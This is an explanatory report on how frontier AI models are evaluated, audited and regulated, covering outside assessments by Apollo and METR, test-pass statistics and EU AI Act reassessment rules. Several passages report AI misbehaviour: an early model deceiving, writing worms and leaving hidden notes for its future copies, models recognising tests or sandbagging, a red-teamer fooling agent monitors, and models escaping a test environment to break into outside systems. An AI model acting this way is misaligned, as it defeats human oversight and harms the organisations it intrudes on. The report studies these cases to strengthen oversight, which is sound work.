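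In the same post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover violence prevention, other safety issues and how well the safeguards worked from July to December 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company has not committed to publishing the error rates of its age prediction or the number of chats it ends. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It gave no figure for earlier quarters or for the number of conversations it had reviewed, so the total can't show whether detection is improving.

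### Surveillance and wrongful interruptions

To find people in crisis, a company has to analyse very private conversations, nearly all of them from people who are not in danger. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 960,000 people correctly each week and 800,000 by mistake. The people flagged by mistake might include novelists, nurses and people grieving for a friend. An unneeded hotline number would do them little harm, but a closed chat or a message to a parent could make them less willing to talk about suicide.

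Users have already objected to a milder measure, the switch to another model in sensitive chats, which drew what Turley called "strong reactions". He replied that the aim was to handle these moments with extra care, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI reports that the safety summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. Adults whom the software misclassifies as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, but they have to share more personal information to do so.

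In August 2025, OpenAI's human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but the company was not referring self-harm cases, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". This policy limits the harm from false alarms but leaves some people without emergency help. For teenagers, OpenAI has put more weight on safety. Tech Policy Press accepts that safety and privacy can conflict but questions whether they always must, and notes that child safety has been used before to argue for weakening privacy.

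A flag can lead to detention, as it did in one of the referrals that OpenAI cites as a success. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

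## Outside assessments of frontier models: what was tested, when and on what terms

Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT after its release. Other outside groups get earlier or deeper access to frontier models, the most capable ones, but they usually have to agree on terms with the developer.

### What outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, divides this work by its purpose:

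- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether a test measures what it should, or follow the argument from the results to the decision to release.
- Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessors have chosen themselves, which can include trying to defeat the safeguards.
- Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example on a classified subject.

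Different ways of confirming a result catch different mistakes. Rerunning a test may reveal a programming error or a result that depends on particular wording. It won't reveal that the test was badly chosen, because a bad test will produce the same misleading result again. Catching that mistake requires someone to review the design and ask, for instance, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A design review, however, can't catch errors that occur only when the test runs.

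*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), describes independent evaluations as "a snapshot of a given system's capabilities and vulnerabilities". The institute considered the science too new for evaluators to certify a system as safe. It suggested testing again when a developer adds tools or a longer context window, lets customers fine-tune the model, or makes another significant change. Retesting may also be worthwhile when the developer has changed nothing, because outsiders may have found a new way to draw out more of the model's capabilities or bypass its safeguards.

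### Apollo's test of an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo gave the model a goal and placed it in staged situations where deception would help achieve that goal.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reports that the snapshot Apollo Research tested deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally.

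Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour. The early snapshots followed harmful system prompts far too readily, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Anthropic changed the training before release and judged the final model to be roughly in line with other deployed models in its ability and tendency to commit sabotage.

Apollo's published assessment covers only the snapshot, so it would be wrong to quote its advice as a judgment of the model that customers used. But the evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem came from Anthropic. Apollo could have checked that claim independently by running the same scenarios on the final version.

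### Claude Opus 4.6 and evaluation awareness

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first had access.

In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time. These tests are therefore not evidence for or against the model, and Apollo's name in the system card does not mean that the model passed.

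Evaluation awareness can make a good result very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model passes a scenario 99% of the time. An unsafe model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is checking, but it recognises most tests, so it passes 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the tested model is safe by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the scenario were realistic enough that the unsafe model passed only 20% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by about 5.

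Awareness that a test scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes the scenario for fiction may behave badly because the story seems to need a villain.

OpenAI counted mentions of a test in Astra's written reasoning, a method that misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

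Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo had raised the same concern about the low deception rates of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that full evaluation reports and transcripts could help outsiders tell whether a model's good behaviour was real or came from memorising answers or recognising that it was being tested. Assessors with access to a model's activations could also use probes to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

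### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are mostly confirmation. Its staff examine whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions.

The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Constantin reports that the company has no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the harm.

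METR reviewed the section on misalignment and the section on automated research, which deals with the danger that AI will take over so much research that progress outruns people's ability to manage it. The two reviews had different terms:

| | Misalignment | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Date of review | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Time since the models' cut-off date | 97 days | 113 days |
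| Material | The internal version of the Risk Report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto publication and redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| Use of those rights | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback | METR describes all redactions that were important to its conclusions |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

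The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even this fairly light review gave readers information they could not have worked out from the published report.

On automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a capability level meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious.

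METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a wider investigation published the same day. In the wider investigation, METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which is when readers would most want to see it.

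Neither review of the Risk Report assesses models that came after 15 July, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 by the time the reviews appeared. The misalignment review's conclusion becomes weaker with each more capable model if the models it assessed were safe mainly because they couldn't do much damage.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

Even a large test with perfect results leaves room for many failures in use. Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the results are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

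(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would still pass all 3,000 tests one time in twenty. Over 100 million similar uses, it would fail about 100,000 times:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
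|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true number may be far lower, or zero. The calculation gives only the highest rate that fits comfortably with the results.

Human experts can't run close to three million tests. The AI Security Institute notes that expert red-teaming usually covers fewer subjects than automated testing and tries each scenario only once. Automated tests are cheaper, but the number of runs can overstate the evidence. If testers write 300 scenarios and run each one ten times, and a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the 3,000 runs are worth about 300 independent tests, and the limit is about 1% rather than 0.1%.

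The tests must also resemble real use. If testers try only short conversations, but 1% of real conversations continue for hundreds of messages and the model fails in half of those, the overall failure rate would be 0.5%. That is five times the supposed upper limit, and would mean 500,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. If a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The limit becomes

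p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)n)

If the model recognises 80% of 3,000 tests as tests, only 600 count and the limit rises to 0.5%. Testers don't know the actual share, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Finally, the limit holds only while the system stays the same, as it did not when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If testers can reproduce a dangerous answer, that version of the model has the fault, regardless of the results of the other 2,999 tests. Apollo did not need a confidence interval to advise against releasing the early version of Opus 4.

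### What limited access and short testing leave out

Outside testers often receive a version that differs from the product. An early snapshot may lack some of the final training. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer may also switch off the classifiers. Tests of such a version, like OpenAI's tests of Astra without its safeguards, leave out the protection that users have. But testing only the protected product can make a dangerous model look harmless until somebody discovers a jailbreak, so assessors need both versions.

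What else they need depends on the question. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Send prompts; read answers and written reasoning; use versions with fewer safeguards | Fine-tune it; see the probabilities of output tokens and the classifiers' responses | Read and change activations; test the classifiers directly |
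| Information | System prompt, tools, list of safeguards and their measured performance | Tool configurations, detailed evaluation methods | Full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A release that depends on the result |

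Level 2 access can help testers find rare failures. With level 1 access, testers have to sample answers, and they would need about 10,000 attempts to see a one-in-10,000 answer once. With level 2 access, they can read the probabilities directly and may find it with a single prompt. This works best when the dangerous answer is short and predictable, such as "yes" or the name of a chemical. A harmful essay can begin in many ways, so testers still have to sample many answers.

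Nobody outside the developers appears to have had level 3 access to a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They believe companies could already offer level 2 without much added security risk. Still, the worry about leaks is reasonable, because testers who can probe the classifiers learn where they are weak, and an attacker could use a stolen copy of their notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and tests on the developer's premises.

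Published testing times are far shorter than the 20 business days in the table, which European rules also treat as adequate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

By the UK institute's own estimates, little testing fits into that time. Its lightest tier of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that include manual work take one to two weeks, and a deep assessment with full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. In less than a week, testers can rerun existing tests and look for obvious faults, but they can hardly design the kind of new experiment Apollo thought it needed for Opus 4.6.

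Starting earlier gives testers more time, but developers may keep changing a model until its release, so testers who start four weeks early may study something quite unlike the final version. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on an early version and repeat a smaller set of tests on the final one. The repeated tests must check for every serious fault found earlier and include enough prompts to detect new ones.

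### The case for outside assessments

Supporters of outside assessment compare it with relying on what developers publish about themselves, so they can favour it without believing that it can certify a model as safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that other industries have a poor record of companies "checking their own homework", and that AI systems get less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

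An outside assessor can find a fault while there is still time to fix it. Apollo warned Anthropic before Opus 4 went on sale, and the UK institute says developers can strengthen their safeguards after feedback on particular attacks. Independent tests that confirm a company's own worrying results also make those results harder to dismiss.

Outsiders also check the developer's reasoning. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey's other weaknesses included a small sample and questions that were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

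METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, although it found that the report had not established this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. But by May, its own evaluations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field.

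The most ambitious argument for assessments is that they can rule out some dangers by showing that a model lacks a capability. If a model can't carry out a complex cyberattack even after testers have removed its refusals, given it good tools and trained it on similar tasks, then rewriting its system prompt or breaking a filter won't enable it to. Such a result should remain valid after many of the changes that make a test of behaviour out of date. Testers also avoid some of the arithmetic above, because they don't have to estimate how often a model will choose to do something it can't do.

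It is hard to establish that a model really can't do something. The UK institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. A model might hide its ability in the test, and someone may later make the same weights more capable by building software around them. The finding also stops applying when the developer trains a more capable model.

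### Repeated reviews

The obvious way to keep an assessment current is to repeat it. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. A study of a set period can include models that a company uses internally but never sells, which a test before public release would miss.

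Repeated assessments give each conclusion less time to go out of date, but the reviews are still slow compared with the industry. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and METR's reviews of the August report appeared more than three months after the date it covered. If that pace continues, by the time the next review appears, the latest reviewed conclusions will be about models roughly nine months old.

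According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its 2025 sabotage report that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This is useful if the scope depends on something measurable, such as a limit on capability, but otherwise it amounts to a forecast about untested models.

### Assessors inside the company

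In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders study the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

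Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic could have blocked the October review of misalignment because it was arranged before these terms.

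On an earlier visit, described in METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans, so the exercise needs repeating as models change.

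Assessors who work on site can examine a new model or a changed setting when it appears, without waiting for the next report. This answers much of the objection to one-off evaluations, but only for what the assessors think to examine. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, even though its own employees had full access during that time.

The public also has to trust the assessors' judgement under this arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's offices, on its equipment, may find it hard to stay operationally independent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat a test if the evidence behind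 it is redacted.

### Audits whose conclusions expire

Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to financial auditing, in which independent experts examine a whole company. The auditors would verify its safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo, which might expect to do such audits, but the proposal also includes strict conditions for auditors, who would have to disclose financial ties, for example, and wait before moving between an audit role and a job in the industry.

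The proposal has four assurance levels. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more non-public information and assess the company more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

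Under one proposal for auditing systems that change, every finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically if any of them fails. For example, a finding might hold only while a certain model snapshot is in use, its filters run on four named routes and customers can't fine-tune it. Auditors would periodically review what changes slowly, such as governance, and investigate again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously check what changes quickly, such as the configuration and the model's answers through its API.

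Under such a scheme, retraining GPT-4o would have voided any finding tied to the earlier weights, and the old instructions that reached Grok would have voided any finding tied to its system prompt. The public would at least have known that the earlier findings no longer applied.

Replacing a lapsed audit result takes time. GPT-4o received about one major update every ten weeks, so an audit that took four weeks after each update would have given users a current finding for only about six weeks in ten. Auditing each version before release would close the gap, but it would delay every update by four weeks, including those that fix safety problems. Developers and auditors would have to agree on which changes need only a quick automated check, and a change that looks minor may still cause trouble.

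*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. Cotra wants the evidence itself made public, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

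Her objection applies much more to some claims than to others. An auditor can already check every day which snapshot a company is running and whether its filter blocks a test prompt on each listed route. Daily checks would help much less with a claim that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers, because nobody yet agrees on what to measure.

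## Rules that require repeated assessment: the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to keep assessing them after release. A voluntary code of practice sets out which changes call for a new assessment and how long a developer may go without one.

### Who has to reassess, and from when

The Act regulates models separately from the products that companies build with them. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. It has "systemic risk" if it is about as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company that puts a model with systemic risk on the European market is its provider and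 has four extra duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model may be the provider of a high-risk system but have none of the duties for systemic risk. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's rights before they start using them, and update the assessment if relevant elements change (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

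In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake it for a general pause. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
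| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

### What the code requires

Independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers can sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a provider who follows the code complies with the Act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

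Before release, a provider carries out a full assessment in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with tests and other evidence, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. When it tests its safeguards, it must also consider whether anyone has bypassed them or switched them off. This requirement would cover a case like Anthropic's contractor platforms, provided the company knew that its filters were off.

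The provider then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In it, the provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues proposed similar conditions for audit findings, but here the provider writes and checks the conditions itself. The AI Office does not have to approve a model before it goes on sale.

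After release, the provider continues to run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies, based, for example, on time or on a change in who can use the model. It also has to monitor the model. The code lists eleven possible methods, including user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logs, but doesn't require any particular one. A company that runs its own product on its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model in that product. The provider must normally also give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

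The provider has to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. Examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer that materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one
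- evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

If a deliberate change prompts the update, the provider must complete a full assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete them.

For its most capable models, the provider must also update its report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The provider can call a model similarly safe only if it foresees no materially different danger, the model scores essentially no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider knows of no other difference likely to make the model materially more dangerous.

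Independent outside evaluators have to take part in the full assessment unless the model is similarly safe or the provider can't find anyone qualified. A provider that can't find anyone must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty. The code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. This is a guide, not a minimum, so a provider could defend a shorter test. But less than a week, the time Apollo and the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be hard to justify for a new kind of experiment.

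Incident reports have firmer deadlines:

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

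The reporting deadline is counted from when the provider learns of the model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A provider that monitors its model badly may therefore have a later deadline. The code partly counters this by requiring providers to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider releases its most capable model on 1 March. By 1 September it has trained the model further to follow instructions more closely, and it wants to add a tool that lets the model run programs on a user's computer.

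The code lists further training as an example of something that can materially change a model, but the provider must judge whether it did in this case. If the model used to answer 1.0% of dangerous biology questions and now answers 1.1%, the provider could reasonably call the change immaterial. It could not reasonably say that of a rise to 5%, but the code sets no threshold between the two. If the change is material and weakens the case for accepting the risk, the provider must carry out a full assessment before customers get the new version. Under the 20-day guide, that would take at least four weeks.

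The new tool does not change the model's weights, but it might let a model that could only describe a cyberattack carry one out. The provider's obligations depend partly on what it tested in March. The code requires tests to match the tools that a provider plans to offer, and lets the provider reuse earlier results that still apply. If the provider tested the model with this tool in March, it may have little left to do. If it did not think of the tool until July, it has no such results and would struggle to argue that the change is immaterial.

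Two changes can also matter more together than separately, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. The code has no explicit rule on whether to judge changes one at a time. The safest reading is that developers should compare the version about to go on sale with the one described in the last Model Report. Otherwise, ten updates could each raise the model's score on a biological-weapons test by two points, 20 in total, without triggering an assessment.

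The six-month rule limits this problem. The provider owes an updated report in September anyway. It can't use the exception for unchanged models, because the model has a new tool and any change, material or not, rules the exception out. Unless another exception applies, the provider's judgement of whether the changes are material therefore mainly decides whether it must finish the assessment before customers get them or can release them immediately and finish it by the six-month deadline. If the provider had made the same changes on 1 April and called them immaterial, people could have used the new version for five months before a full assessment was due.

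If the model then used its tool to break into another company's server, the provider would have five days to report a serious breach. The break-in would also be grounds for updating the Model Report again.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to medical software differently. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers can include when they apply to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, their benefits and risks, and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

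For example, a program that detects strokes on brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of scans, with false alarms on no more than 5% of healthy ones. The manufacturer could release a new version to hospitals at once only if it met both requirements. If the manufacturer wanted the program to detect tumours too, it would have to apply again, because that would change the device's intended use.

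Some of this would work for general-purpose models. A provider could list routine updates, such as training on newer documents or adding a language, and commit to a fixed set of refusal tests and a check that its filters run on every route. It would choose the pass marks before it knew the results and before it was under pressure to meet a launch date. In the worked example, nobody would need to debate whether a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% was material.

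Other parts would not carry over. The stroke program has one job, and doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a stroke. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, and even clinicians often disagreed on whether ChatGPT had responded well to a person in distress. A plan, like a regression test, also covers only the failures that someone anticipated. Attackers adapt to a model's safeguards, a problem that the stroke program does not have. The FDA also reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. The AI Office has no such role, so EU lawmakers would first have to give it one.

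The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

### Models that keep learning

In continual learning, a model's weights change as people use it. A coding assistant, for instance, could learn a team's conventions and stop repeating a mistake that its users keep correcting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that regulators should prepare for general-purpose models that learn continually, although no general-purpose model yet did so at scale.

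The same process could weaken the assistant's refusals. Suppose it declines to explain a security flaw, and the user replies that they test systems for a living. Many people who write this are telling the truth and are pleased if the assistant then helps. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant may learn to give in whenever someone objects, even if nobody has attacked it. More frequent testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

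One proposed remedy is a drift bound, which limits how much a model may differ from the version evaluators tested and requires a new evaluation if it exceeds that limit. Developers could easily measure the distance between the old and new weights, but that distance would be hard to interpret, since a little training can change a model's refusals a great deal. A bound on behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers, would be more informative.

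Another proposal is to give each evaluation a validity horizon, or expiry date. In a simple version, let h be the measured rate of harmful answers, L the highest acceptable rate, and v the fastest that the rate is likely to rise per week. The result then stays valid for

T = (L − h) / v

weeks. If h is 1%, L is 2% and v is 0.1 percentage points a week, the evaluation expires after ten weeks. If v is twice as high, it expires after five. The weak point is v, because testers can estimate it only from past drift, and a new group of users might change the model much faster.

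The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests checking after each batch of updates whether the model's internal mechanisms for producing refusals are still there. Such checks could be faster than testing behaviour and might give an earlier warning. But a monitor that looked only for those mechanisms would have missed the problem in the models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned, because those models still produced an internal signal to refuse. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these methods is mature.

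The EU code would fit a continually learning model badly. It requires a provider to finish its assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market, which works only if the change has a release date. Continual learning would have no such date, so reassessment would depend largely on monitoring, the six-month deadline and whatever time-based tests the provider had chosen.

### Cost, vague triggers and self-reporting

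The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the code's extensive obligations may conflict with how companies already organise their work. Full assessments need specialist staff and a lot of computing power, and a company with one model may pay nearly as much per assessment as a company with ten. The code reduces the burden somewhat by letting smaller companies give less detail and all providers reuse results that still apply. It should also rarely delay urgent repairs. For example, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it went back to an earlier model, which would hardly have weakened a case that the risks were acceptable.

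The vague triggers are harder to defend. A provider decides for itself whether a change is material, and has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't. Latham & Watkins adds that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. With exact thresholds, though, a company could keep each update just below the limit. The AI Office could instead reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of changes it considers material.

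The rules also depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about evaluation results. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

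Companies do have reasons to report honestly. The Commission can fine a provider for false, incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), and it can test models itself. The AI Office also has a tool for whistleblowers. But the office's resources are small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or 38 according to McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. More staff would help with a fault the provider hasn't noticed only if they found it themselves.

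### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require providers to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, but so far the Commission has mainly asked questions.

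The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

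In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but it would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

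According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests in October, after the AI Office judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests followed the Hugging Face case and a similar one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

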